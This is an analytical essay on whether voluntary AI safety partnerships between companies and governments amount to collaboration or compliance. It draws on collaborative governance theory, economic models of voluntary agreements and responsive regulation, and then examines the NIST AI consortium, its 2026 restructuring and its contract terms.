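# Voluntary AI safety partnerships between companies and governments: collaboration or compliance?

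## What separates collaboration from compliance

In voluntary AI safety partnerships, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) work with government bodies on the safety of their systems, although no law requires the companies to join. Some partnerships are research consortia with many members. Others are agreements under which a public institute tests a model before its release, pledges that companies make at a government's invitation, or codes of practice that companies can choose to sign. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have used these partnerships since 2023. Observers disagree about whether companies and officials work out together what safety requires or one side writes the terms and the other carries them out.

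Two invented cases show the difference. One company has signed a contract that a government testing centre drafted. The contract obliges it to hand over each new model two weeks before release, so its engineers upload the model, the centre runs its tests, and the release goes ahead on the planned date. Another company meets with a government agency months before release. The agency's staff worry that the model could help with cyberattacks, and the company's staff tell them that it has behaved oddly on long tasks. They settle on tests for both problems and agree in advance how to respond to a bad result, perhaps by delaying the release a month or leaving out certain functions.

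A company that voluntarily joins a safety partnership with a government may be complying or collaborating. It complies when it does what a contract specifies, on terms the government set. It collaborates when both sides shape the aims, share information and take part in decisions, for example by planning tests together. "Voluntary" means only that the company had no legal duty to join. A voluntary scheme can still bind its members by contract, as the research consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does. Compliance is not necessarily worse, since a company that complies with a demanding test may do more for safety than one that collaborates on a weak one.

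### Two accounts of collaborative governance

Scholars of public administration call such joint work collaborative governance. Much of the literature starts from *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008), which defines it as an arrangement in which public agencies directly involve non-state parties in collective decision-making. The process must be "formal, consensus-oriented, and deliberative", and must aim to make or carry out public policy or to manage public programmes or assets. Ansell and Gash draw six criteria from this definition: a public agency or institution starts the forum; its participants include non-state actors; those actors take part directly in decisions; the forum is formally organised and meets as a group; it aims at consensus, even if it often falls short; and its subject is public policy or public management.

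The requirement that participants take a direct part in decisions excludes the most arrangements. Surveys and focus groups don't meet it, because participants can't deliberate with the agency or with one another. An advisory committee meets it only if its advice is closely tied to what the agency decides, and Ansell and Gash note that many such committees are far removed from the actual decision. The agency may have the final say, as long as the others take part in reaching the decision. The requirement for a formal forum excludes ordinary lobbying, in which influence also runs both ways but nobody has organised it in the open. Many public-private partnerships don't qualify either, because they are agreements to deliver a service or perform a task, and making decisions together is secondary. The company with the testing contract has roughly this sort of partnership.

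Ansell and Gash collected 137 published cases to find out when such forums succeed. They had planned to code the cases and analyse them statistically, but the case studies lacked a common vocabulary and had too many gaps. Instead, they built a model from some of the cases, tested it on a random selection of others, revised it and repeated the process. They admit to "a large element of art" in the result.

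The model's starting conditions are how evenly the parties share power, resources and knowledge, what incentives they have to take part, and whether they have a history of conflict or cooperation. Bitter opponents who need each other may collaborate well, while parties with a good deal of trust may fail because each finds it easier to reach its goals alone. The parties' alternatives outside the forum therefore matter a lot. In a Nevada dispute over a tortoise, collaboration succeeded only after a court had refused to strike down the animal's emergency listing as an endangered species, which removed the courts as another way to win.

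Institutional design comes next, by which Ansell and Gash mean the ground rules: who may take part, whether the matter can be settled outside the forum, how clear the procedures are and how transparent the process is. Leadership also matters, and the kind a forum needs depends on its members. If they distrust each other but have fairly equal power, an outside mediator may be enough. If power is unequal or incentives are weak, the forum is more likely to succeed when it is led by a participant the others already respect.

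The model centres on a cycle. The parties talk face to face, and if the talks go well, they begin to trust each other. Trust makes them willing to commit to a process whose result they cannot predict, and commitment helps them reach a shared view of the problem. Early "small wins", such as a jointly established set of facts, give them a reason to carry on. The cycle can also run backwards. Ansell and Gash advise parties with a bitter history not to begin if they cannot spare the time to build trust or cannot foresee any small wins.

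An episode from California shows how much may depend on that trust. According to *Collaborative Governance Practices and Democracy*, environmentalists, business leaders, farmers and local officials spent six years building consensus in the Sacramento Water Forum, and local leaders then organised a similar process for transport and air quality. When environmental groups decided to sue the regional transport agency, some business members were ready to walk out. A businessman and elected official who had taken part in the water forum stepped in.

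*An Integrative Framework for Collaborative Governance* (Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh, 2012) uses a broader definition. It includes any process or structure of public decision-making or management that engages people constructively across the boundaries of agencies, levels of government or sectors, provided that it serves a public purpose "that could not otherwise be accomplished". Government does not have to initiate the process, and no formal forum is needed. A single company and a single agency that plan AI tests together would easily fit this definition, but they would struggle to meet Ansell and Gash's criteria, which call for a multilateral process in which the outside parties can also talk to one another.

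Their framework describes a sequence with feedback, set within a context of law, politics and past relations. Four possible drivers emerge from this context: a leader willing to start the work and take on its early burdens, incentives that make the matter urgent, interdependence (neither side can do the job alone) and uncertainty that neither can resolve by itself. At least one driver must be present for collaboration to start, and having more of them makes a start more likely. In the case of the company that planned its tests with the agency, the agency lacks the model and the company may lack classified knowledge of who would misuse it, so both interdependence and uncertainty are present.

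Once the parties have begun, three processes reinforce one another. Emerson and colleagues call the first principled engagement and divide it into discovery, definition, deliberation and determination. The company and the agency share their concerns, agree on what counts as dangerous, argue over the evidence, and settle on tests and consequences. Repeated engagement, if it is reasonably good, produces the second process, shared motivation. Trust leads to mutual understanding, meaning that each side respects the other's position even when it disagrees. Each then comes to see the other as a legitimate partner, which leads to commitment. The third process is building a capacity for joint action, which consists of procedures, leadership, knowledge and resources. For a model test, this would include secure computers, competent staff and a rule about who may see what.

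Emerson and colleagues distinguish between actions, impacts and adaptation, which people readily lump together as "outcomes". Actions are the steps the parties take, such as running tests or postponing a release. Impacts are the resulting changes in the world, such as fewer successful attacks that use the model. Adaptation is how the parties or their surroundings change in response. A partnership can therefore produce many tests and reports without having any impact.

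The framework presents its ten propositions as "preliminary working assumptions", and other scholars have found it unwieldy. *Clarifying Collaborative Dynamics in Governance Networks* calls it a good start that lacks the clarity and economy of a useful analytical tool, and tries to distinguish collaboration from "authoritative coordination" and "negotiated cooperation". In negotiated cooperation, two parties can bargain hard over a contract and then each perform their half without making another decision together.

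### Joining freely and deciding jointly

Arrangements also differ in how they start. In *National politics aside, governing still takes collaboration across boundaries*, Emerson and Nabatchi summarise a typology from their book *Collaborative Governance Regimes* (2015), in which a collaboration may be self-initiated, independently convened or externally directed. In *Drivers and Dynamics of Collaborative Governance in Environmental Management*, Ulibarri, Imperial and colleagues (2023) give examples that fit each type. Ranchers in Oregon who feared a coming regulation themselves approached federal, state and local agencies and negotiated agreements to protect the sage grouse, a threatened bird, while continuing to ranch. An international network of cities helped a municipality in India set up a collaboration on waste. Elsewhere, a mandate or grant programme imposed the structure.

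Who starts a collaboration is at best a weak guide to how its participants make decisions. An earlier study of 21 partnerships, which Ulibarri and colleagues cite, found more deliberation, shared decision-making and accountability in those that participants had started themselves. But in a set of renewable-energy projects, almost all of them self-initiated, the early phase was turbulent and several projects never became stable.

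People can enter an arrangement freely or be forced into it, and they can make its decisions jointly or have them made by one side. Everyday life has examples of all four combinations. Two neighbours who agree to replace a fence and negotiate its height enter freely and decide together. A person who joins a gym also enters freely, but the gym sets the terms and the new member can only accept or decline them. A court compels jurors to serve, but they reach the verdict together. Taxpayers are compelled to take part and have no role in deciding how officials apply the rules.

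Each of these has a counterpart in public policy. The Oregon ranchers resemble the neighbours, although the ranchers faced the threat of regulation. The company with the testing contract resembles the gym member. The nearest case to the jury in Ansell and Gash is the workforce investment board. A 1998 US law required states and localities that took federal money for job training to convene boards of public and private members, who developed and oversaw policy together. The likeness is imperfect, since the law required governments to convene a board but did not require particular firms to sit on it. An ordinary statutory duty resembles the tax bill, and so may some forums that are called collaborative. Ulibarri and colleagues describe water management in Vietnam, where the participants plainly depended on one another but the central state dominated both the work and the process. The researchers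 who studied it coined the term "captured collaboration".

People most easily mistake an agreement for collaboration when a company signs it freely but the parties do not make decisions together, because outsiders can see the signature but usually cannot see how decisions are made. A company's reasons for signing do not establish that it is collaborating either. Ansell and Gash note that a party may take part to protect its position, gain legitimacy or meet a legal obligation, rather than because it believes that bargaining in good faith will produce the best policy.

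### Six questions for any partnership

The theory yields six plain questions. Few partnerships turn on all of them.

1. Can a party refuse or leave without penalty? Entry is free only if refusal is cheap. Easy exit has a cost of its own, though, because as Emerson and colleagues point out, members who can leave cheaply will drift away when the results disappoint them.

2. Who decides? A seat at the table is not enough. *The Rise and Fall of Energy Democracy* gives a useful sign of joint decision, which is that the plans and decisions belong to the collaboration and not to a single participant.

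3. What information passes each way? Two-way communication is part of Ansell and Gash's idea of collaboration. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, put it at the centre of theirs, defining collaboration in the oversight of AI as an exchange of reliable information and commitments. "Reliable" is an important word in that definition, since a company can send an agency a great deal of material that the agency has no means of checking.

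4. Who sees the results? Openness reassures participants that the forum is not a cover for private deals. For outsiders it is often the only way to judge whether a partnership did anything.

5. What follows a bad finding? Commitment, for Ansell and Gash, includes a willingness to abide by a result that one does not fully support. Emerson and colleagues found little research on whether joint decisions lead to the action needed to implement them, so one cannot assume that a finding will have consequences merely because both sides accepted the test.

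6. What changed that would not have changed otherwise? This is the hardest to answer. Partners often act separately, over years and under other pressures, and careful companies may be the ones that join in the first place.

The theory offers little help with that last question. Ansell and Gash could not determine whether collaboration works better than the alternatives, because very few of their 137 cases measured policy results. Most studies assessed whether the parties had negotiated in good faith, reached consensus and liked the process. A later review of case evidence in *Individuals in Collaborative Governance for Environmental Management* identifies strong incentives to join and a firmly institutionalised process as key factors in success, but success is an unreliable measure. Ulibarri and colleagues report watershed partnerships that looked healthy to their own members but disappointed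 outsiders, who saw no real difference in the water problems that had prompted them. An AI company and an agency could likewise be pleased with their partnership even if it did little about the risks it was meant to address.

### Objections to the theory

Critics of collaboration have long worried about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Regular meetings and a wish for agreement seem to make this more likely. Ansell and Gash cite a study of Ontario, where the government tried to make policy on job training and workplace safety collaboratively, but firms undid the attempt by reaching senior officials through "informal channels". American environmental groups have been sceptical of collaboration because business interests are cohesive and easy to organise, while the people who benefit from conservation are many and scattered, so the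 two sides rarely have equal strength. Differences in expertise can add to the imbalance, since some participants cannot follow a highly technical discussion. With AI, the agency itself may have this difficulty, because the developer usually knows its own model best.

Defenders reply that industry will seek influence in any case, and that a formal forum at least makes that influence visible. They also propose remedies, such as deliberately supporting weaker parties and having a neutral agency lead. Critch and Krueger add that a committee drawn from several institutions is less likely than a single institution to take a dangerous risk, whether by accident or on purpose, though they concede that collaborating institutions may collude or slide into groupthink. The Ontario case weakens the defenders' first reply, because the firms there had a formal forum and bypassed it, and the proposed remedies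 help only where somebody is both able and willing to apply them.

Government can also capture the other participants. Ulibarri and colleagues describe how, in some of the renewable-energy projects, powerful public bodies used institutional rules to "co-opt and shut down" the movement that had started the work. Tight legal control over officials guards against some of this, but it also makes collaboration harder. In the sage grouse partnerships, the agencies had to comply with the Endangered Species Act or face lawsuits, so they could offer their partners less flexibility. The partners also lost trust because the agencies answered to the law and not to them.

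Ansell and Gash treat broad inclusion as a source of legitimacy, but they warn that it is harder to find representatives for people who are widely scattered or whose potential harm is far off. That describes the public's stake in AI safety fairly well. Exclusion can also backfire: environmental groups shut out of the Fox River Coalition in Wisconsin set up their own forum. The usual remedy is for organisers to seek out missing groups and help them take part. Ulibarri and colleagues suggest that in a polarised setting it may be wiser to start with a moderate core that can build trust, then bring in others later. However, a core group that is comfortable working together may never do so, and its members have a ready excuse when a test involves secret model data.

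The last objection is that requiring consensus may lead the parties to settle on the least that all can accept, or to reach no decision. Defenders answer that a process can aim at consensus without requiring it, and that some forums start with a consensus rule and switch to another if they get stuck. This deals with stalemate well enough, but it does less about questions that never reach the agenda because everyone expects a dispute. A company and an agency might easily agree on how to test a model, for example, but never discuss whether a failed test should stop its release.

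## Why companies join voluntary schemes

A company that joins a voluntary scheme takes on work that no law requires, so it presumably expects something in return. Most theory about what it expects comes from pollution control, where regulators have long made agreements with firms. Economists who study these agreements have concentrated on one motive, the hope of avoiding a law that would cost more.

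### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled this motive as a negotiation. A regulator bargains with one firm, or with a representative of its industry, over how much pollution the firm will cut, as Segerson and Wu (2006) describe the set-up. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes based on a textbook by Charles Kolstad, gives a simple version of such a game. The regulator offers an agreement. If the firm accepts, the legislature leaves the matter alone. If the firm refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The firm accepts when

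cᵥaᵥ ≤ p × cₘaₘ

Here aₘ is the amount of pollution the law would make the firm cut, and cₘ is the cost of cutting each unit under the law. The amount and unit cost under the voluntary agreement are aᵥ and cᵥ. The left side is the firm's cost under the agreement, and the right side is its cost under the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes. Voluntary cuts cost less per unit because the firm can choose its own method.

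The same reasoning applies to testing AI systems. In this invented example, a proposed law has a 25% chance of passing and would require ten weeks of testing before a release, at $2 million a week. Refusing an agreement therefore costs the company an expected $5 million (a quarter of $20 million). Voluntary testing costs $1 million a week, so the company will accept up to five weeks. If the law's chance drops to 5%, the company will accept only one week, although the system is as dangerous as before.

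The regulator has a limit too. It will reject an agreement that is worth less to society than the chance of a law, so it requires that

B(aᵥ) − cᵥaᵥ ≥ p × [B(aₘ) − cₘaₘ]

where B is the social benefit. Suppose that testing is worth $12 million a week at the start and that this value falls steadily, by $1 million with each week. The law would then produce a net benefit of $50 million, and a 25% chance of it is worth $12.5 million. The regulator can get that from a voluntary agreement of about 1.2 weeks. Any length between 1.2 and five weeks leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal, and bargaining power decides where in that range they settle. A regulator that knows the company's costs and can make one final offer gets five weeks. A company in the same position gets away with little more than one.

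*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) showed that with a single firm, there is always a deal that benefits both sides. In the example, two and a half weeks of testing would be such a deal. The company would pay $2.5 million instead of an expected $5 million, and society would get well over a quarter of the law's benefit, because the first weeks of testing are the most useful. The paper also found that a higher chance of legislation generally raises the agreed level, and that a high enough chance makes the socially best level possible but not certain. In the example, the best voluntary level is eleven weeks, which the company would accept only if the law had at least a 55% chance of passing.

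A company can also try to make a law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats the probability of a law as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluter lobby, and still finds that agreements improve on the alternative. In the AI example, though, lobbying that cuts the law's chance from 25% to 5% could save the company up to $4 million in testing, so it would be worth paying for. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is less hopeful about schemes in which government offers modest help and good publicity, which may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out a tax. If so, many companies' willingness to join may indicate that nobody expects a law.

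### Several firms under one threat

When several companies face the same threat, each would like the others to do the work of avoiding it. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faced an emissions tax unless it met a joint target, and found that a sub-group of firms still had a reason to take part.

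Another invented case shows how this can happen. Five AI companies each face an expected cost of $5 million from a law, and the government will drop the law if the industry carries out nine weeks of testing in total, at $1 million a week. No company will pay the full $9 million alone, but two companies would pay $4.5 million each to avoid the law. Neither could then leave without bringing back the threat of the law, and the other three would pay nothing. If a third company joined, each member would pay only $3 million, but any one of them could then leave and expect the remaining two to carry on.

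Including every firm can also weaken an agreement. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) found that when a regulator bargains with several firms, the one most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome. A pledge that every leading developer has signed may therefore reflect what the most reluctant of them would accept.

### Good faith as a repeated game

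The threat of a law may explain why a company signs, but the company must then keep deciding whether to do what it promised. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) analyses this kind of decision for firms already subject to regulation. It treats enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did.

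Scholz based his figures on two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more, and at lower cost, than the scrubber the law required. In another, a firm fought the agency over a similar rule, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it at minimal efficiency. Scholz used rough estimates for these two outcomes and made up the figures for the other two. Each cell below gives the yearly cut in pollution, which the agency wants to increase, followed by the firm's yearly cost.

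| | Agency is lenient | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm acts in good faith** | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

If they meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, regardless of what the agency does, and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, regardless of what the firm does. They end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would have done better if the firm had acted in good faith and the agency had been lenient.

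Repeated meetings can change this if the agency plays tit for tat. It starts out lenient, turns strict in the round after the firm evades, and becomes lenient again once the firm complies. A firm that cheats once saves $1 million, but to restore leniency it must comply for a round under strict enforcement, which costs $4 million instead of $2 million. Let w be the value to the firm of a dollar in the next round relative to a dollar now, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. Cheating pays only if $1 million is more than w × $2 million, so w must be below 0.5. Scholz put w at 0.8 for a typical industrial firm, which would therefore normally do better by complying.

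Cooperation breaks down when the firm has little reason to care about the next round, for example because it is close to bankruptcy or expects the rules to change soon. Slow detection has the same effect. Scholz calculated that if the agency needs two years instead of one to discover what the firm did, w, the weight the firm gives to the next round, falls from 0.8 to 0.64. By the same arithmetic, it falls to about 0.41 after four years, and cheating becomes the firm's better option. An agency that cannot tell whether an AI company has withheld a test result would have the same problem.

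The agency can also undermine the arrangement. If it values the political support it gains from leniency more than 25 tons, it will always be lenient and the firm will always evade, which Scholz calls the enforcement equivalent of capture. The agency may instead crack down on everyone after a well-publicised disaster, leaving firms unrewarded for past good faith. It may also use the resources it saves on cooperative firms to demand even more from those firms.

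Cooperation in this game involves much less than collaboration. The firm does more than a strict inspector could make it do and the agency overlooks trivial breaches, but they need not decide anything together. The game also assumes that the agency can be strict. If no law backs a scheme, an agency can respond to a broken promise only with measures such as bad publicity, exclusion from the scheme or a call for legislation.

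### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) adopted Scholz's tit for tat but thought his picture of the firm too simple. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and accompanied inspectors in several industries. He found nursing homes that agreed to costly improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers said they did so because it was the law or because it was best for the residents. Other managers cared only about money, and the same person could act from either motive at different times.

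Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended trying persuasion first. Punishment is expensive, insults people who were trying to do the right thing, and encourages firms to look for loopholes, which officials then close with ever more detailed rules. But purely self-interested firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades, so the regulator also needs sanctions of increasing severity. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these responses as a pyramid because most cases should be settled at the bottom. Their example starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally permanent loss of the licence.

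The middle steps matter because a single drastic penalty is rarely credible. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and the station knows this. Gradual escalation also discourages firms from stalling in the hope of negotiating more lenient terms, since every delay moves them closer to a heavier penalty.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a similar pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base. If self-regulation fails, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules and a public authority approves and can enforce them. The next step is direct regulation with penalties. A voluntary AI scheme belongs at the base. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, self-regulation is less likely to work if the government can't escalate to direct regulation, so they would expect a voluntary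 scheme with no prospect of a law to disappoint.

The evidence for this was suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that almost never used their enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that they could not tell from the data whether these agencies achieved more than the rest.

Critics have questioned whether the enforcement pyramid works outside favourable conditions. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesises that the pyramid's success depends on whether a regulator can bring the law into line with what the regulated community thinks is right. Firms that regard a rule as illegitimate may see escalation as bullying. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what such theories offer a regulator that has trouble detecting breaches and cannot easily redeploy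 its staff. The detection problem is serious for AI, because an agency that cannot see a breach does not know when to escalate.

*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* suggests that officials liked the idea partly because it endorsed their professional autonomy, even though gradual escalation proved hard to carry out. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise the risk of capture and propose giving citizens' groups a formal role in regulation to counter it. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite defends the theory by listing studies that he regards as evidence that it works, including a systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime, but the list is not a neutral sample because he co-authored the theory.

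### Other motives, and the duties they favour

Concern for its reputation can lead a firm to do more than the rules require. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, explains this as an investment in a good name among repeat customers. But executives whose companies had been through public scandals told Braithwaite and his colleague Brent Fisse that they valued their reputation for its own sake, and few were worried about lost earnings.

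Some schemes offer companies practical help, such as technical advice, while others offer easier treatment by the regulator. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Performance Track, a US Environmental Protection Agency scheme whose members could report less often and got more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of water permits. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, doubts that rewards work as well as penalties, because firms tend to treat rewards as a game.

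A firm may also join to shape the rules that will later bind everyone, perhaps in a way that suits it better than its competitors. *Voluntary Environmental Actions* lists this among the reasons for acting before there is a law. For similar reasons, a company may want regular access to officials even when no standard is under discussion.

These motives imply different patterns of behaviour once a company has joined.

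| Motive | Duties the company is likely to keep | Duties it is likely to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a law | Those that legislators are watching, while a law remains likely | Costly ones, once the bill has died |
| Reputation | Public ones, such as publishing a safety policy | Those that outsiders cannot check, or that would embarrass it |
| Technical help | Tests that improve its own product | Sharing findings that mainly help rivals |
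| Early influence on standards | Joining working groups and commenting on drafts | Applying a standard that it failed to shape |
| Access to government | Meetings, briefings and whatever officials ask for | Those that officials do not follow up |
| Belief that the duty is right | Costly ones, even if nobody is checking | Paperwork that its staff think pointless |

Companies usually have several of these motives at once, so a kept promise may reveal little about why they joined. Publishing a safety policy costs little and is visible, so a company could do it for nearly any of these reasons. Delaying a profitable release because of a fault that only the company knows about reveals much more, because among the motives in the table, only the belief that it is right gives the company a strong reason to do so.

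*Voluntary Environmental Actions* warns that a programme may produce no real improvement, because careful companies are the most likely to join. A later review, Segerson's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management* (2013), concluded that voluntary approaches can work in some contexts if governments design them carefully, but are unlikely to work otherwise.

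## The NIST consortium and its contract

A company that wants to influence AI standards early can join a research consortium of nearly 300 organisations at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. To join, an organisation normally signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the contract that federal laboratories use for joint research with outside parties. Little is public about how the consortium works in practice, so the contract is the best evidence of who decides what.

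### Founding and membership

NIST set up the consortium in November 2023, three days after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. In its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited organisations to help build a "new measurement science", which in practice means reliable ways to find out what an AI system can do and how it fails. NIST listed nine tasks, including benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, guidance on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), tools for authenticating digital content, and research into how people make sense of AI in different settings. It promised that the work would be "open and transparent" and stated that the project served the priorities of the executive order, so the White House had set the broad aims before any member joined.

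Applicants had to send a letter describing their intended role, their expertise, and the data, models or other resources they would bring. NIST chose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. According to NIST, more than 600 letters arrived between 2 November and 15 January, and over 200 organisations had become members by 8 February 2024, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the launch.

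The first members had little in common beyond an interest in AI. NIST's (2024) list includes Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, but also Bank of America, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation. NIST collected launch statements from members including a hospital, a Japanese start-up, California's technology department and a company that provides mental health care to children.

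Ansell and Gash treat wide inclusion as a source of legitimacy, so such breadth would normally count in a forum's favour. But selecting members in order of application does not balance their interests. A large company with a policy department can also send people to every working group, while a small charity may have staff for only one.

### What the working groups produced

The members met online for most of 2024. GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* describes the plenary at the University of Maryland that December as their first chance to gather in person. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* reports that the consortium had more than 290 members by then, and that their work covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security.

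Members presented three pieces of work at the plenary. One was a study of how organisations could share their risk-management data through a voluntary reporting template based on NIST's guidance for generative AI. Another, on testing whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covered what a model can do, who might exploit it and how, and how evaluators should design their tests. The last examined the difficulty of preventing deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

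These are sensible subjects, and the chemical and biological work addresses a serious risk. But all three were about methods, and NIST's summary contains no finding about any particular model and mentions no company that changed its practice as a result. Emerson and colleagues would class the results as actions, which may or may not have had an impact.

Members' own accounts add little, because neither of the two below describes a disagreement or how the members settled one. In *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, Werner (2024) writes on behalf of an AI auditing company that was proud to attend the plenary, and describes it as a members-only event. GW Engineering, part of a member university, quotes a participant who said that members joined because "we see the importance of working together". The 2024 launch statements don't help either,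 because they could only express hopes for what the consortium would do.

### The group on society and technology

Civil-society organisations could join on the same terms as companies, but at least one advocate thought her concerns lost out early. At a November 2023 workshop to plan its AI safety work, NIST proposed working groups that included one on Society and Technology. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, recalls asking NIST to have every group deal with civil-society concerns, since bias and discrimination also affect evaluation, red-teaming and synthetic content. By her account, NIST did not act on the request, and the Society and Technology group became the Safety and Security group.

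Oduro is an advocate describing what happened to her own proposal, and NIST may have had reasons that she does not give. But the public record fits her account of the result. NIST's founding notice included "the intersection of society and technology" among the nine tasks. By the plenary, none of the five work areas had that name, and one was model safety and security. Some members may have welcomed the change, since security is easier to test than fairness, but it removed the only group that focused on AI's effect on the public.

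She also thinks the problem predates the Trump administration. She argues that because NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, its duty to support industry always conflicted with its duty to hear academics and civil society, and that even under Biden, NIST often dealt inadequately with bias.

### A quiet period and a new name

At the plenary, NIST was not accepting new members but expected to do so in 2025. The consortium was still closed to new letters of interest in June 2025, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). That month the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, to which the consortium belonged, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium kept its old name for almost another year. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future plans, although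 more than 290 organisations were still under contract.

On 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, revised its research scope and invited new members. FedScoop, a news site covering US government technology, described the new name as part of a continuing shift in approach to AI under President Trump. In July NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, twenty months after the plenary. Some groups may have kept working in the meantime without publicity.

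NIST assigned the work to six task groups:

- The zero drafts group prepares early versions of standards for testing AI systems, which NIST will then submit to the private bodies that write standards.
- The annotation group supports ARIA, a NIST programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- The evaluation and measurement group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
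- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Its aim is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis.
- The documentation group designs standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group resumes work from the earlier consortium.

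The March presentation shows that zero drafts and ARIA were NIST projects before the restart, and BENGAL serves another agency's needs. Members are therefore joining work that government has already outlined. The evaluation group seems to give them the most freedom, because its task is to decide which questions matter. The zero drafts could give them the most influence, since a company that helps write an early draft may shape a standard that its competitors later have to follow.

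The purpose of the consortium also changed. In 2023 NIST wanted measurement to promote "safe and trustworthy AI". In May 2026 it dropped those adjectives and wrote of promoting the development and use of AI. The wording changed again after an executive order of 29 September 2026 on the "Era of Super Intelligence", and NIST had rewritten the consortium's joining page by 20 October. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, cites the order as the reason NASA is revising its own communications.

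| | November 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What measurement should promote | Development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI | Development of super intelligence |
| Description of the work | "Open and transparent", and a hub for interested parties | A hub for interested parties |
| Expertise sought in this version only | AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods, fairness | Security vulnerabilities |

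Much of this is a change in wording, and engineers can go on doing the same work under different terms. Ten of the seventeen kinds of expertise that NIST sought in 2023 are still on the list, including governance, testing and explainability. The list no longer names red-teaming, but looking for security vulnerabilities involves a good deal of it. Fairness and socio-technical methods are also gone, and nothing left on the list covers them. The removal of "open and transparent" may also matter, because NIST now plans to give the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members.

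### The contract, clause by clause

NIST published an evaluation copy of the original CRADA so that organisations could read the terms before they joined. The template requires each member to pay $1,000 and to make an intellectual contribution. The fee is trivial for Amazon and affordable for most charities, and the larger burden is the skilled staff time that membership takes. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a commercial summary of the May notice, describes membership as free, so NIST may have dropped the fee, or the summary may be wrong.

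The contract asks only for "reasonable efforts", so it is hard to say how much time members must give. Research contracts often use such language because nobody can promise a discovery. But a developer could send one engineer to a monthly call, keep its most relevant findings to itself and probably remain within the contract. A member that joined mainly for its reputation would find these duties easy to meet.

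Members can sit on steering committees, which work under a consortium manager from NIST, who has final authority in all decisions. This can still be collaboration, since Ansell and Gash allow the public agency to make the final decision if the other parties take part in reaching it. But the manager can also listen to members and then do what NIST had already planned. For example, if a committee wanted to study how easily users can get around safety filters and the manager preferred to measure productivity, the committee would have to accept the manager's choice.

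The contract requires members to hold back their own results until NIST has published the collective ones, which then enter the public domain. This stops a company from releasing only the part of a joint study that makes its product look good, and it lets outsiders use the results for free. It also lets NIST control the timing. For example, if a university found during group work that a widely used test for dangerous biological knowledge misses half of the cases it should catch, other evaluators might keep using the test until NIST published.

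The original agreement excludes national-security testing of specific models. NIST tests individual developers' unreleased models under separate agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The consortium is therefore unlikely to produce a finding that could delay a release, so it hardly needs to decide what should follow a bad result. Since the restart, separate groups have been able to do national-security research, but PolicyRisk notes that NIST alone decides who may take part in them.

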